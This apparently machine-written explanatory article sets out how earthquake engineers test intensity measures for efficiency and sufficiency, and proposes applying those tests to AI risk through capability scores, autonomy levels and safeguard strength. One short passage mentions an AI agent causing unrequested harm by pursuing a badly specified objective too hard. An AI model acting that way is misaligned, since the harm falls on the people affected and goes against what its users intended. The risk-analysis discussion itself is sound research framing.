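# Efficiency and sufficiency tests for choosing an intensity measure for AI hazards

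## What is a hazard intensity measure?

A hazard intensity measure is a number, or a short list of numbers, that describes the strength of a hazard event and is used to predict the damage. Examples are wind speed for hurricanes and water depth for floods. For earthquakes, engineers have several candidate measures, which they compare using two tests, efficiency and sufficiency.

Anyone estimating the yearly harm from AI systems must similarly choose a measure of how strong an AI hazard is. Three obvious candidates are how capable a system is, how freely it acts and how well its protections hold. No published study appears to have tested any of them for efficiency or sufficiency, so conclusions about AI reached this way rely on an analogy with engineering and are not yet based on measurements.

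### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

Intensity measures are part of catastrophe models, the computer models that insurers and governments use to estimate disaster losses. Until the early 1990s, much of the insurance industry relied on historical data, according to the World Bank's *Catastrophe Risk Models*. Many insurers adopted the models after Hurricane Andrew struck Florida in 1992 and caused insured losses far above what past experience had suggested.

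A catastrophe model keeps three kinds of knowledge apart. The hazard part is a catalogue of simulated events, tens or hundreds of thousands of them, each with a size, a location, a frequency and a strength at every place it reaches. The exposure part lists what stands in the way: buildings, crops and people, with details such as construction type and number of storeys. The vulnerability part relates the strength of the hazard to the damage each type of asset suffers. The World Bank gives the example of 50 percent damage at sustained winds of 150 kilometres per hour. (Insurers add a fourth part for deductibles and policy limits, which does not matter here.)

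The intensity measure connects the first part to the third. Verisk, a company that sells catastrophe models, describes two steps. For each simulated event, the model computes the hazard intensity at each affected site, then estimates the damage there from that intensity and the asset's vulnerability. The second step uses a damage function, which gives the expected damage or loss at each value of the intensity measure. Details of a simulated earthquake, such as which fault broke and how deep, affect the damage estimate only through the intensity measure.

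### Magnitude at the source, shaking at the site

Magnitude, the most familiar number for an earthquake, is a poor intensity measure because it describes the earthquake's size at its source. As the United States Geological Survey (USGS) explains in *What is the difference between earthquake magnitude and earthquake intensity?*, an earthquake has one magnitude wherever it is measured, but it causes different intensities of shaking in different places. These intensities differ partly because of distance from the earthquake and the type of ground.

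The earthquake that struck Mexico on 19 September 1985 had a magnitude of 8.1. Engineered structures near the epicentre, the point on the surface above where the rupture began, generally came through well, according to *The Mexican Earthquake of 19th September 1985* (1986), a report by the British earthquake survey team EEFIT. The worst damage to engineered structures was 400 kilometres away, in the Lake Zone of Mexico City. Çelebi, Sahakian and colleagues (2018) report that the earthquake caused 4,287 casualties and destroyed or heavily damaged 5,728 buildings there. They identify the city's position on a filled lakebed as a main reason why distant earthquakes harm it so badly. A prediction based only on magnitude and distance would have been wrong about where the worst damage occurred.

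Places at nearly the same distance from a fault can shake very differently in the same earthquake. Baker (2015), in *Introduction to Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, plots recordings from the 1999 Chi-Chi earthquake in Taiwan. Between 1 and 3 kilometres from the rupture, one common measure of shaking ranges from 0.15 g to more than 1 g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity.

Engineers measure the hazard at the site. The simplest measure is peak ground acceleration, the largest acceleration of the ground during the earthquake. Acceleration is a natural choice because it relates directly to force, and building codes prescribe how much horizontal force a building should withstand.

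How a building responds to shaking, however, depends on its natural period, the time it takes to sway once back and forth when left to itself. USGS's *Earthquake Hazards 201* gives periods of about 0.2 to 0.6 seconds for buildings of fewer than seven storeys and 0.7 seconds or longer for tall ones. Ground motion with a period far from the building's has little capacity to damage it. Spectral acceleration takes this into account because it is the peak acceleration response of a simple oscillator with the same natural period as the building.

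To calculate it, engineers imagine a mass on top of a weightless rod and shake the base with the recorded ground motion. The mass then obeys

$$\ddot{u}(t) + 2\zeta\omega\,\dot{u}(t) + \omega^2 u(t) = -a_g(t), \qquad \omega = \frac{2\pi}{T}$$

Here u is the displacement of the mass relative to the ground, the dots stand for rates of change over time, a_g is the recorded acceleration of the ground and T is the natural period. The symbol ζ is the damping, which says how quickly the swaying dies out. Building codes assume 5 percent of the critical value, the least damping at which the mass would not oscillate at all. Spectral acceleration at period T is the largest total acceleration the mass reaches:

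$$SA(T) = \max_t \left|\ddot{u}(t) + a_g(t)\right|$$

If the rod is extremely stiff, T is close to zero and the mass moves with the ground. Peak ground acceleration is therefore the limit of spectral acceleration as T approaches zero.

The difference between the two measures helps explain the earthquake damage in Mexico City. A team from the Canadian National Committee on Earthquake Engineering linked the moderate damage near the epicentre to fairly low accelerations there, about 15 percent of g, at high frequencies. In the damaged parts of the capital, soft soil had turned the motion into a long-lasting, almost pure back-and-forth sway with a period of about two seconds. Many buildings of 6 to 20 storeys suffered severe damage. Tall buildings respond strongly to motion with a two-second period, but peak ground acceleration does not measure period.

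Which of two earthquakes is stronger may therefore depend on the building. Baker compares a magnitude 6.5 earthquake on a fault 10 kilometres from a site with a magnitude 7.5 earthquake on a fault two or three times as far away. The smaller, nearer earthquake produces higher spectral accelerations at short periods, while the larger one produces higher ones at long periods.

### The risk integral

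Once there is an intensity measure, the yearly risk to a building follows from two curves. The first is the hazard curve, which gives for each level of shaking the average number of times a year that the site experiences something stronger. The second gives the probability of damage at each level of shaking; engineers call it a fragility curve. Clemett et al. (2023), in *Evaluation of typology-specific fragility curves used for risk-targeted seismic*, combine the two in an integral that in slightly shortened notation reads

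$$\lambda_c = \int_0^\infty P(F \mid a)\,\left|\frac{dH(a)}{da}\right|\,da$$

- λ_c is the average yearly rate at which the building fails, where failure means collapse.
- a is the value of the intensity measure, here peak ground acceleration.
- P(F | a) is the probability that the building fails, given a ground motion of intensity a. (The full version also conditions on the acceleration for which engineers designed the building.)
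- H(a) is the hazard curve, the average number of times a year that the shaking exceeds a.
- |dH(a)/da| da is the yearly rate of shaking that falls in the narrow band between a and a + da. The hazard curve slopes downwards, since strong shaking is rarer than weak shaking, and the bars turn the negative slope into a positive rate.

To estimate how often a building will collapse, we multiply how often each level of shaking occurs by how likely it is to collapse the building, then add up the products. The following example uses invented figures for one building and groups the shaking into four broad bands.

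| Peak ground acceleration | Times per year | Probability of collapse | Collapses per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.2 g | 0.015 | 0.001 | 0.000015 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 g | 0.004 | 0.02 | 0.00008 |
| 0.4 to 0.8 g | 0.0009 | 0.2 | 0.00018 |
| above 0.8 g | 0.0001 | 0.7 | 0.00007 |

The last column adds up to 0.000345 collapses per year, or one in about 2,900 years. Roughly half of the risk comes from the third band, where the shaking is strong enough to be dangerous and still frequent enough to contribute substantially. Replacing P(F | a) with the damage function gives the expected yearly loss instead of the collapse rate.

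Engineers often split the second curve into smaller steps. Moehle and Deierlein (2004), in *A Framework Methodology for Performance-Based Earthquake Engineering*, set out the version developed at the Pacific Earthquake Engineering Research Center in California:

$$v(DV) = \iiint G(DV \mid DM)\; dG(DM \mid EDP)\; dG(EDP \mid IM)\; d\lambda(IM)$$

IM is the intensity measure and λ(IM) is its hazard curve. EDP, the engineering demand parameter, is the response of the structure, such as how far one floor shifts sideways relative to the next. DM is the physical damage, and DV is the quantity a decision-maker cares about, such as repair cost, downtime or casualties. Each G is the probability that one quantity exceeds a given value, given the value of the quantity before it in the chain, and v is the yearly rate at which DV exceeds a chosen level. Moehle and Deierlein state the underlying assumption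 that each step depends only on the step immediately before it. This means that the earthquake affects the building's response only through the intensity measure, which may not hold for real buildings.

### Why one number, and what gets lost

One minute of shaking, sampled a hundred times a second in one direction, produces a ground-motion record of 6,000 values. In principle, an analyst could keep them all. *Analyzing the Sufficiency of Alternative Scalar and Vector Intensity Measures* (Jalayer, Beck and Zareian) describes the alternative to an intensity measure as a full probabilistic description of the ground motion over time.

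The risk integral needs a yearly rate for whatever one puts into it. Baker points out that even for a single number, an engineer could read the hazard curve directly from observations only by watching a site for thousands of years. In practice, seismologists build the curve from models of where earthquakes start and how large they are, together with predictions of the shaking each would cause. This is routine for one number, but doing it for every possible 6,000-value record would take a far more elaborate model. A single number also lets seismologists and structural engineers work separately. Seismologists produce the hazard curve, structural engineers produce the damage curve, and they only have to agree on the quantity along the horizontal axis.

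Reducing a hazard to an intensity measure loses information. Peak ground acceleration describes one instant of the shaking and omits how long it lasted, how many strong cycles it had and at what periods. Spectral acceleration keeps more of what matters to one building, but a real building also vibrates in faster modes that strain different parts of the structure, and USGS notes that some researchers think measures of this kind represent damage from long duration badly. Because features other than peak ground acceleration also affect the load, two earthquakes with the same peak ground acceleration can leave one building standing and bring down an identical one. *Uncertainty and sensitivity analysis of functional risk curves based on Gaussian processes* (2017) therefore treats the occurrence of damage as random at each value of peak ground acceleration.

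Describing an event with a single number loses some information, so an intensity measure should keep as much as possible of what is needed to predict damage. Luco and Cornell (2007), in *Structure-specific scalar intensity measures for near-source and ordinary earthquake ground motions*, define two criteria and say both are necessary for an accurate assessment. An intensity measure is efficient if damage varies little among events with the same value of it. It is sufficient if, once you know its value, no other feature of the event helps you predict the damage.

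An intensity measure can be efficient without being sufficient. Suppose that damage at 0.3 g also depends on duration, and that engineers draw their damage curve from short earthquakes. The damage in their sample might scatter very little, but the curve would still be wrong for a site where earthquakes last longer. Spectral acceleration has an advantage in sufficiency. USGS reports that, for a certain type of structure, some researchers found that the response dep
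ended only weakly on magnitude and distance once they knew the spectral acceleration, and that the same does not hold for peak ground measures.

The efficiency and sufficiency of an intensity measure depend partly on what the hazard affects. For example, GEM's *Fragility Models*, part of the documentation for the OpenQuake earthquake-risk software, lists the most efficient intensity measure for each class of building.

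### Three candidates for AI

AI safety researchers already use the vocabulary of catastrophe models. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) write risk as hazard times exposure times vulnerability, where hazard means how severe and how prevalent the source of danger is. They call the equation notional and say the multiplication sign only indicates that the factors interact. To calculate risk with it, as in the building example above, someone has to choose a number to represent severity.

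One candidate intensity measure is a capability score, which is an AI system's result on a test, such as the share of fifty simulated attacks on a computer network that it completes. AI risk modellers also use such scores as key risk indicators, measurable quantities from which they infer the parameters of their models.

Another candidate is autonomy level, which is how far an AI system is allowed to act without human approval. Its values are usually ordered categories. For example, a programming assistant has low autonomy if a person must approve every command, and high autonomy if it can run commands overnight unsupervised.

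Safeguard strength is how much effort it takes to obtain harmful help from an AI system despite its protections. One could express it as the number of hours a skilled tester needs to get instructions the system normally refuses to give.

### What counts as a hazard event

None of the three can be tested for efficiency or sufficiency until someone defines the hazard event. The risk integral counts events per year and assigns damage to each, so it must be clear where one event stops and the next begins. Seismologists have to decide this too. USGS removes aftershocks from the earthquake catalogue behind its hazard maps, partly because the method needs independent events, but some people argue that aftershocks should count because they also do damage.

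The choice of what counts as an event matters more for AI. If an event is the release of a new system, each event has its own capability score, but there are only as many events as releases. If an event is a single attempt by one person to do harm, thousands of events may involve the same system and share one capability score, and any difference in harm between them counts as scatter that the score doesn't explain. The same measure, tested on the same history, could therefore look efficient under one definition and very inefficient under the other.

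Two kinds of event cover most of what people worry about, and they need separate treatment.

The first is misuse, in which a person uses an AI system to try to cause harm. Hendrycks and Mazeika define a threat as a hazard with intent to exploit a vulnerability, and in misuse the intent is the person's. One attempt can serve as the unit, from the first request to the system until the person succeeds or gives up.

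The second is harm that nobody asked for, caused by an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by acting through software tools. Hendrycks and Mazeika describe one way this could happen, where a system pursues a badly specified objective too hard and produces results that conflict with what people value. The natural unit is one run of the agent on one task.

In both cases the count has to include attempts and runs that ended without harm. An earthquake that cracks no walls still belongs in the data, because without it we would overestimate the probability of damage at that level of shaking.

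## How is efficiency measured?

Engineers measure efficiency by simulating how a building responds to many recorded earthquakes. They then calculate the dispersion, which is the standard deviation of the logarithm of damage at a given intensity. A more efficient intensity measure has a smaller dispersion. These studies usually use the largest drift ratio as a proxy for damage. The drift ratio is the sideways shift of one floor relative to the next, divided by the height of the storey.

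### How many earthquakes to run

The efficiency criterion grew out of the practical question of how many ground-motion records an engineer has to run to test a building. American guidelines of the 1990s called for three to seven. Engineers were supposed to use the largest damage if they ran three records and the average if they ran seven or more. Shome and Cornell (1999), in *Probabilistic Seismic Demand Analysis of Nonlinear Structures*, objected that these numbers had no explicit basis.

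Shome and Cornell pointed to a project on steel buildings in which engineers had scaled records to match a target as closely as possible. The buildings' responses still varied widely. Some records were mild, some moderate, and some "rogue", with effects far above the average. They called the scaling method inefficient because three to seven records from such a mixture give an inaccurate estimate. In their own analyses, which included a 5-storey and a 20-storey frame building, spectral acceleration at the natural period worked well for structures of moderate period.

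Luco and Cornell turned this idea into a formal criterion. They modelled three buildings with moderate to long periods under two sets of records, one of ordinary earthquakes and one of shaking close to the fault. One of their new measures was relatively efficient and sufficient for all three buildings and both sets. Their proposals included a measure that accounts for a building's second mode of vibration and for permanent bending. According to *Information-Based Relative Sufficiency of Some Alternative Ground Motion Intensity Measures* (Jalayer, Beck and Zareian, 2012), Luco and Cornell showed that this measure predicts the response of moment-resisting frames, whose beams and columns are rigidly joined, better than spectral acceleration does.

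### The calculation

The engineer applies each record to the building model and notes the largest drift. Each run becomes a point on a graph, with the logarithm of intensity on the horizontal axis and the logarithm of damage on the vertical one. The next step is to fit a straight line through the cloud of points:

$$\ln D_i = \ln a + b\,\ln IM_i + e_i$$

D_i is the damage in run i and IM_i is the intensity of the record. The constants a and b describe the line, and e_i is the residual, the vertical distance from the line to the point. A straight line on logarithmic scales means that median damage follows a power law, a·IM^b. The dispersion is the standard deviation of the residuals:

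$$\beta = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} e_i^2}{N-2}}$$

N is the number of runs. The divisor is N − 2 because the line's two constants are estimated from the same data. Khosravikia and Clayton (2020) give this formula in *Updated evaluation metrics for optimal intensity measure selection*, and so does the *Efficiency* page in the documentation for OpenQuake, the earthquake-risk software.

Because the residuals are logarithmic, β measures scatter in proportion to the median. If β is 0.3 and the residuals follow a bell curve, about two thirds of the runs fall within a factor of e^0.3, or 1.35, of the median.

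The dispersion also determines how many runs the engineer needs. The average of n independent results has a standard error of β/√n, so reaching a standard error of ε takes

$$n = \left(\frac{\beta}{\varepsilon}\right)^2$$

runs. Halving the dispersion cuts the number of runs to a quarter. Strictly, the formula applies to runs at a single intensity. Estimates near the ends of a fitted line need more runs than estimates near the middle, but the number still grows with the square of β. If the data are real incidents instead of simulations, the same formula gives the number of incidents needed.

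### The Van Nuys hotel

Jalayer and colleagues applied the method to a seven-storey reinforced-concrete hotel in Van Nuys, Los Angeles, which engineers have studied since the San Fernando earthquake of 1971. Its columns have an old design and can bend only a little before they fail. The researchers modelled the long direction of the building, which has a natural period of 1.5 seconds, and ran the model with 30 real earthquake records, all from stiff soil 15 to 35 kilometres from the source of the earthquake.

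The table gives their results for five single-number measures. The last column, calculated from their dispersions, shows how many runs each measure requires for a given precision, relative to the number required with spectral acceleration.

| Intensity measure | Slope b | Dispersion β | Relative number of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral acceleration at 1.5 seconds | 0.82 | 0.1444 | 1 |
| Peak ground acceleration | 0.8309 | 0.3656 | 6.4 |
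| Geometric mean of spectral acceleration at the first two periods | 0.85 | 0.1824 | 1.6 |
| Two-mode elastic measure | 0.837 | 0.1334 | 0.85 |
| Two-mode inelastic measure (Luco and Cornell) | 0.5393 | 0.3945 | 7.5 |

The 6.4 for peak ground acceleration is (0.3656/0.1444)². An engineer would need 3 runs with spectral acceleration and 14 with peak ground acceleration to estimate the median drift with a standard error of about 10 percent. With the seven records of the old guidelines, the standard error would be about 5 percent for spectral acceleration and 14 percent for peak ground acceleration.

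The dispersion also says how much to trust a prediction for a single earthquake. At a spectral acceleration of 0.3 g, the fitted line gives a median drift of 1.3 percent, and about two thirds of records should produce between 1.1 and 1.5 percent. At a peak ground acceleration of 0.3 g the median is 1.0 percent, but the same share of records spreads from 0.7 to 1.5 percent. (These figures treat the constant that Jalayer and colleagues tabulate as a itself. Their regression equation would make it the logarithm of a, which would imply drifts of tens of percent.)

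Luco and Cornell's measure did worst, even though it was designed to improve on spectral acceleration. Its formula helps explain why:

$$IM_{1I,2E} = \frac{S_d^I(T_1)}{S_d(T_1)}\,\sqrt{\left[PF_1\,S_d(T_1)\right]^2 + \left[PF_2\,S_d(T_2)\right]^2}$$

S_d is the largest displacement of a simple oscillator at the period of the first or second mode, T₁ or T₂. The participation factors PF₁ and PF₂ weight the two modes. The square root alone is the elastic measure in the table. The fraction in front adjusts it for yielding. In that fraction, S_d^I is the largest displacement of an oscillator that yields and then keeps bending without losing strength.

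The hotel, by contrast, reaches its ultimate capacity at a drift of only 1.8 percent and then loses strength steeply. Jalayer and colleagues explain that when it doesn't collapse, it responds roughly linearly, which suits spectral acceleration. The two-mode measures in the table differ only in the yielding adjustment, so this adjustment accounts for the rise in dispersion from 0.1334 to 0.3945.

Spectral acceleration easily tracks a building's response when that response is almost linear. Grigoriu's *Do seismic intensity measures (IMs) measure up?* challenges the assumption that it tracks the response of complex nonlinear structures well enough.

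Jalayer and colleagues also tried pairs of numbers. Spectral acceleration at both periods brought the dispersion down to 0.1333, while adding the earthquake's magnitude to peak ground acceleration reduced it only from 0.3656 to 0.3576. Another pair combined spectral acceleration with epsilon, which describes how far a record's spectral acceleration lies above or below the value expected for its magnitude and distance. Here the dispersion rose slightly, from 0.1444 to 0.1457. An extra variable can't make the line fit worse, but it adds a constant to estimate, so the divisor falls from 28 to 27. With only 30 records, that outweighed the small improvement in fit. (The study also compares the measures in bits of information, which is a test of sufficiency.)

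The dispersions are somewhat uncertain because they are estimated from only thirty records. A standard deviation estimated with a divisor of 28 has a standard error of roughly 13 percent. The dispersions for spectral acceleration and peak ground acceleration differ by far more than that. Those for peak ground acceleration and the inelastic measure differ by only 8 percent, so another set of records might reverse the order of these two measures.

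### Practicality and proficiency

A small dispersion is not enough to make a measure useful. If damage hardly varies in the data, the dispersion will be small for any measure, even one unrelated to damage. Engineers therefore also look at the slope b, which they call practicality. A slope near zero means damage barely changes as intensity rises.

Padgett, Nielson and DesRoches (2008), in *Selection of optimal intensity measures in probabilistic seismic demand models*, used practicality alongside efficiency to choose a measure for whole portfolios of highway bridges. Khosravikia and Clayton credit them with combining the two into one number, proficiency:

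$$\xi = \frac{\beta}{b}$$

Lower values are better. Solving the regression for the intensity needed to reach a given level of damage means dividing by b, so the logarithm of that intensity has a standard deviation of β/b. Proficiency is therefore the width of the fragility curve. OpenQuake calculates it from the intensities at which the probability of damage reaches 16 and 84 percent, and the result equals β/b exactly if no run ends in collapse.

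For the Van Nuys hotel, proficiency is about 0.18 for spectral acceleration, 0.44 for peak ground acceleration and 0.73 for the inelastic measure. The inelastic measure compares much worse on proficiency than on dispersion alone because its slope is also low.

A study of Texas highway bridges shows how much the slope can matter. In *Should Engineers Be Concerned About Vulnerability of Highway Bridges*, Khosravikia, Potter and colleagues (2018) ran 64 model bridges under ten records each and used peak ground acceleration as the measure. Dispersion ranged from 0.79 to 1.80 depending on the component, partly because the bridges differed. For sideways movement, dispersion was similar for the expansion bearings (0.93) and the abutments, the supports at the ends of the bridge (0.91). But the slope was 1.37 for the bearings and 0.14 for the abutments, so doubling the peak ground acceleration multiplies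 the median movement of the bearings by about 2.6 and increases that of the abutments by only 10 percent. Proficiency is 0.68 for the bearings and 6.5 for the abutments, so peak ground acceleration is a very poor predictor of damage to the abutments.

Khosravikia and Clayton object that the slope depends on the range of the intensity measure, which makes comparisons between measures unfair. For example, squaring peak ground acceleration keeps the same information and the same dispersion, but it halves the slope and doubles the proficiency value. Khosravikia and Clayton suggest replacing the slope with the share of the observed range of log damage that the fitted line covers. They also divide the dispersion by the range of damage so that engineers can compare different components. These changes remove the dependence on scale, but a single extreme record can change a range considerably.

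Khosravikia and Clayton also report earlier comparisons. Mackie and Stojadinovic compared fifteen measures for Californian highway bridges and favoured spectral acceleration and spectral displacement at the natural period. Padgett and her co-authors compared ten for bridge portfolios in the central and eastern United States and preferred peak ground acceleration, possibly because the bridges in a portfolio have many different natural periods and no single period represents them all. Hariri-Ardebili and Saouma examined more than 70 measures for a concrete gravity dam and found that peak ground velocity was the best of those that describe only the ground motion.

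### How scatter enters the yearly risk

Scatter also changes the risk estimate itself. Cornell and co-authors published a short formula for this effect in 2002, as part of a programme to improve steel-frame buildings after the Northridge earthquake of 1994. It assumes that the hazard curve is a power law:

$$H(x) = k_0\,x^{-k}$$

The exponent k is the steepness of the hazard curve. If k is 3, shaking twice as strong is eight times as rare.

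Let x\* be the intensity at which median damage reaches the level of concern. Without scatter, damage exceeds that level whenever the intensity exceeds x\*, so the yearly rate is H(x\*). With scatter, an unusually damaging record gets there at a lower intensity and an unusually harmless one at a higher intensity. The intensity required is x\*·exp(−βz/b), where z is a random number from the standard bell curve. Averaging the hazard over z gives

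$$\lambda = H(x^*)\;\mathbb{E}\!\left[e^{k\beta z/b}\right] = H(x^*)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{k^2\beta^2}{2b^2}\right)$$

The last step uses the fact that the average of e^{tz} is e^{t²/2} for any constant t. (The full formula also adds the scatter in how much drift the building can withstand.)

The factor is always greater than 1 because weak shaking is more common than strong shaking, so moderate earthquakes that do unusually heavy damage outnumber severe ones that do unusually little.

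With an assumed k of 3, the factor for the Van Nuys hotel is about 1.15 for spectral acceleration and 2.39 for peak ground acceleration. An engineer who ignored scatter would underestimate the yearly rate by 13 percent using spectral acceleration and by 58 percent using peak ground acceleration.

The hotel's true rate is the same whichever measure engineers use, and with perfect estimates a lower H(x\*) would offset the larger factor for peak ground acceleration. But using that measure makes the answer depend more on the correction, which is sensitive to errors. If the dispersion is off by 13 percent in either direction, the factor for spectral acceleration stays between 1.11 and 1.20, while the one for peak ground acceleration ranges from 1.9 to 3.0. If the assumed steepness k is 4, the factors become 1.28 and 4.7.

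Using the same k for both measures is a simplification. In a real calculation, each measure's k would come from its own hazard curve. This also solves the problem with squaring a measure, because squaring halves both k and b, so the factor stays the same.

### When the scatter changes with intensity

The regression gives one dispersion for the whole range of shaking, which assumes that damage scatters by the same proportion in weak earthquakes as in strong ones. Real structures often violate this assumption. *Improved Probabilistic Seismic Demand-Intensity Relationship* (Chen, 2022) cites earlier work by Jalayer in which dispersion tended to grow with spectral acceleration. It also cites a study by Freddi and co-authors in which the assumption failed for local measures of damage, whichever intensity measure was used.

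If scatter grows with intensity, a single dispersion can make a building look safer than it is. Suppose the dispersion is 0.2 in weak shaking and 0.5 in strong shaking, and the data contain equally many runs of each. The pooled estimate would be about 0.38, which gives a 3.4 percent chance that damage in strong shaking exceeds twice the median. The true chance is 8.3 percent. The ranking of two measures can also depend on the mix of records, since one may be more efficient in weak shaking and the other in strong shaking.

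When the scatter varies with intensity, a plot of the residuals against intensity often shows a fan shape. Formal tests for this include the Breusch–Pagan and White tests. One remedy is to fit two lines that meet at some intensity, each with its own dispersion. Chen notes that researchers usually choose the meeting point by judgement, that the probability of damage jumps there, and that the scatter often still varies along the second line. Another remedy is to give less weight to the more scattered observations, but the right weights are hard to determine.

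Chen instead estimates the median and the scatter together, and lets the logarithm of the variance change with intensity:

$$\ln \sigma^2(IM) = \gamma_0 + \gamma_1 \ln IM$$

Here σ is the dispersion at a given intensity, which is constant when γ₁ is zero. On a model of a four-span concrete bridge, this approach produced better-calibrated prediction ranges than the ordinary regression.

Collapsed buildings need separate treatment because they have no meaningful drift to plot. OpenQuake fits the line only to runs without collapse and estimates the probability of collapse with a second regression. The dispersion then describes only the buildings that stay standing, so a measure may look efficient even if it predicts collapse poorly.

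## How is sufficiency tested?

Engineers usually test sufficiency with a regression. They take the variation in damage that the intensity measure leaves unexplained and check whether it depends on magnitude or distance. A measure can pass because the data are too few or too scattered to reveal a dependence. A newer method from information theory compares two measures in bits of information and has no pass mark.

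### Conditional independence

Sufficiency is a case of what statisticians call conditional independence. With D for damage, IM for the intensity measure, M for magnitude and R for distance, it requires

$$P(D > d \mid IM, M, R) = P(D > d \mid IM)$$

for every level of damage d. Magnitude can still be related to damage overall, since large earthquakes usually shake the ground harder. But among records with the same intensity, those from large earthquakes must do no more damage than those from small ones.

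The risk integral depends on this property. In full, the yearly rate at which damage exceeds d is

$$\lambda = \iiint P(D > d \mid a, m, r)\; f(m, r \mid a)\,\left|\frac{dH(a)}{da}\right|\,dm\,dr\,da$$

Here f(m, r | a) is the mix of magnitudes and distances that produces shaking of intensity a at the site. If the measure is sufficient, the first factor doesn't depend on m or r, so it comes out of the integral over them. The mix integrates to 1, which leaves the shorter formula with a single damage curve. If the measure is insufficient, the curve that engineers fit is an average over the earthquakes in their sample, and it may be wrong for a site with a different mix.

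In the invented example of the risk integral, shaking of 0.4 to 0.8 g had a 0.2 probability of collapsing the building. Suppose the true probability is 0.1 in moderate earthquakes and 0.4 in large ones, and two thirds of the records came from moderate earthquakes. The average is still 0.2, but at a site where only large earthquakes shake the ground that hard, the correct probability is 0.4. Correcting this one band raises the estimated collapse rate from one in about 2,900 years to one in about 1,900. Running more records with the same mix would not fix the error, because the average would still be about 0.2.

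Engineers could keep magnitude and distance in the formula. *Comparative assessment of alternative methods for evaluating the optimality of ground motion* (Dahal, Burton and Handcock, 2023) describes this as possible but often impractical, because it takes more computation and the records have to match the site's mix of earthquakes at every level of shaking.

### Regressing the residuals

The usual test starts from the residuals e_i of the regression that measures efficiency. Abdelmalek-Lee and Burton, in *Ground Motion Intensity Measures for Post-Earthquake Evaluation using Strong Motion Building Response*, describe a second regression, which fits these residuals to a feature of the earthquake such as magnitude:

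$$e_i = c_0 + c_1 M_i + \eta_i$$

The slope c₁ shows how much the unexplained part of damage changes with magnitude, and η_i is whatever remains. Engineers then calculate a p-value, the probability of getting a slope at least this far from zero if the true slope is zero. If the p-value is above 0.05, they call the measure sufficient with respect to magnitude. They repeat the test for distance.

Another version puts magnitude into the first regression alongside intensity. The two versions give the same slope for magnitude only if magnitude and intensity are uncorrelated, although Dahal and colleagues treat them as equivalent. If the correlation is ρ, the slope from the residual test is on average only 1 − ρ² times the true slope, because the regression on intensity alone attributes part of magnitude's effect to intensity. In Abdelmalek-Lee and Burton's data, magnitude has a correlation of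 0.74 with cumulative absolute velocity, which adds up the absolute acceleration over the whole earthquake. A correlation of that size would shrink the slope to about 45 percent of its true value.

Engineers can avoid this problem by scaling all the records to the same intensity before running the building model. Then any remaining trend with magnitude can't be due to intensity.

These tests usually detect only straight-line trends. If both the smallest and the largest earthquakes did unusually heavy damage for their intensity, the fitted slope could be zero and the measure would pass. Burton (2022), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of ground motion intensity measures for structural response simulation*, points out that the tests also ignore interactions between features such as magnitude and distance.

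Dahal and colleagues compared the straight-line test with one that fits flexible curves and considers magnitude and distance together. For drift in the top storey of a four-storey wooden apartment building, peak ground acceleration passed the straight-line test easily, with p-values of 0.89 for magnitude and 0.86 for distance. In the flexible test, these fell to 0.05 and 0.008. Every test must assume something about the shape of the relationship, because natural earthquakes almost never have exactly the same intensity. The main result of *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (2018) concerns the difficulty of testing conditional independence in general, not just for earthquakes.

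### Passing for lack of data

A p-value above 0.05 doesn't show that the slope is zero. It may only mean that the data can't distinguish the slope from zero. The standard error of the slope is roughly

$$SE(c_1) \approx \frac{\beta}{s_M\sqrt{N}}$$

where β is the dispersion, s_M is the standard deviation of magnitude among the records and N is the number of records. A large dispersion, a narrow range of magnitudes or a small sample all make a real dependence harder to detect. The test therefore favours inefficient measures, because their scatter hides the trend.

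This seems to have happened with the Van Nuys hotel. When Jalayer and colleagues added magnitude as a predictor alongside peak ground acceleration, the coefficient on magnitude was 0.625, which means that an earthquake half a unit larger in magnitude causes about 37 percent more drift at the same peak ground acceleration. But the dispersion barely fell, and with 30 records the drop corresponds to a p-value of about 0.14. By the usual rule, peak ground acceleration would count as sufficient with respect to magnitude.

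The 95 percent confidence interval for the coefficient runs from about −0.2 to 1.5, so the 30 records are compatible with no effect but also with a doubling of drift for every half unit of magnitude. If the true coefficient were 0.625, a test on a sample like this would detect it about three times in ten. Detecting it eight times in ten would require roughly 100 records with the same range of magnitudes.

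Very large samples cause the opposite problem, because even a trivial dependence becomes statistically significant. Dahal and colleagues used 826 pairs of records, and most of their ten measures failed. For the four-storey building, spectral acceleration failed the drift test with p-values below 0.0001 for both magnitude and distance, and so did the duration of shaking. The researchers also measured how much the predicted distribution of damage changes when magnitude and distance are added, on a scale where zero means no change. The total was only 0.006 for spectral acceleration but 0.23 for one measure of duration, nearly 40 times as much.

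Whether a measure passes depends partly on how many records the engineers used. Abdelmalek-Lee and Burton cite a 2023 study by Burton and Baker that found this. A confidence interval for the slope, converted into a percentage change in damage, avoids much of the problem because it shows how large the dependence might be and how uncertain the estimate is.

### Efficient but insufficient, and the reverse

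For the four-storey building, spectral acceleration was one of the two most efficient measures for drift but failed the sufficiency test for both magnitude and distance. Peak ground acceleration left more scatter but passed both straight-line tests. With 826 pairs of records, a shortage of data is unlikely to explain why it passed, although the flexible test did find some dependence.

The ranking of peak ground acceleration and spectral acceleration can reverse for another kind of damage. Abdelmalek-Lee and Burton studied 479 recorded responses from 150 Californian buildings in 35 earthquakes. They compared six measures for predicting the largest acceleration of any floor, which matters for equipment and ceilings. Peak ground acceleration was the most efficient, with a dispersion of 0.43, but it failed the sufficiency tests for both magnitude and distance. Spectral acceleration was the least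 efficient, with a dispersion of 0.85. It failed for distance but passed for magnitude, with a p-value of 0.24. That pass is weak evidence of sufficiency, because so much scatter could easily hide a trend.

### Epsilon

The residual test covers only the features that engineers think of testing. For a long time these were mainly magnitude and distance. Baker and Cornell (2005), in *A vector-valued ground motion intensity measure consisting of spectral acceleration and epsilon*, found that another feature, epsilon, also predicted damage. Epsilon expresses the gap between a record's spectral acceleration and the expected value in standard deviations:

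$$\varepsilon = \frac{\ln SA(T) - \mu(M, R)}{\sigma}$$

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the logarithm of spectral acceleration, taken from a standard prediction equation. Most records have an epsilon between −2 and 2, and the average is close to zero.

Baker and Cornell scaled 40 records to the same spectral acceleration and applied them to a model of a seven-storey concrete frame. They regressed the logarithm of drift on magnitude, distance and epsilon, one at a time, and repeated this at 13 levels of shaking. Distance had no significant effect. The median p-value was 0.06 for magnitude and 0.05 for epsilon, so the two looked about equally important.

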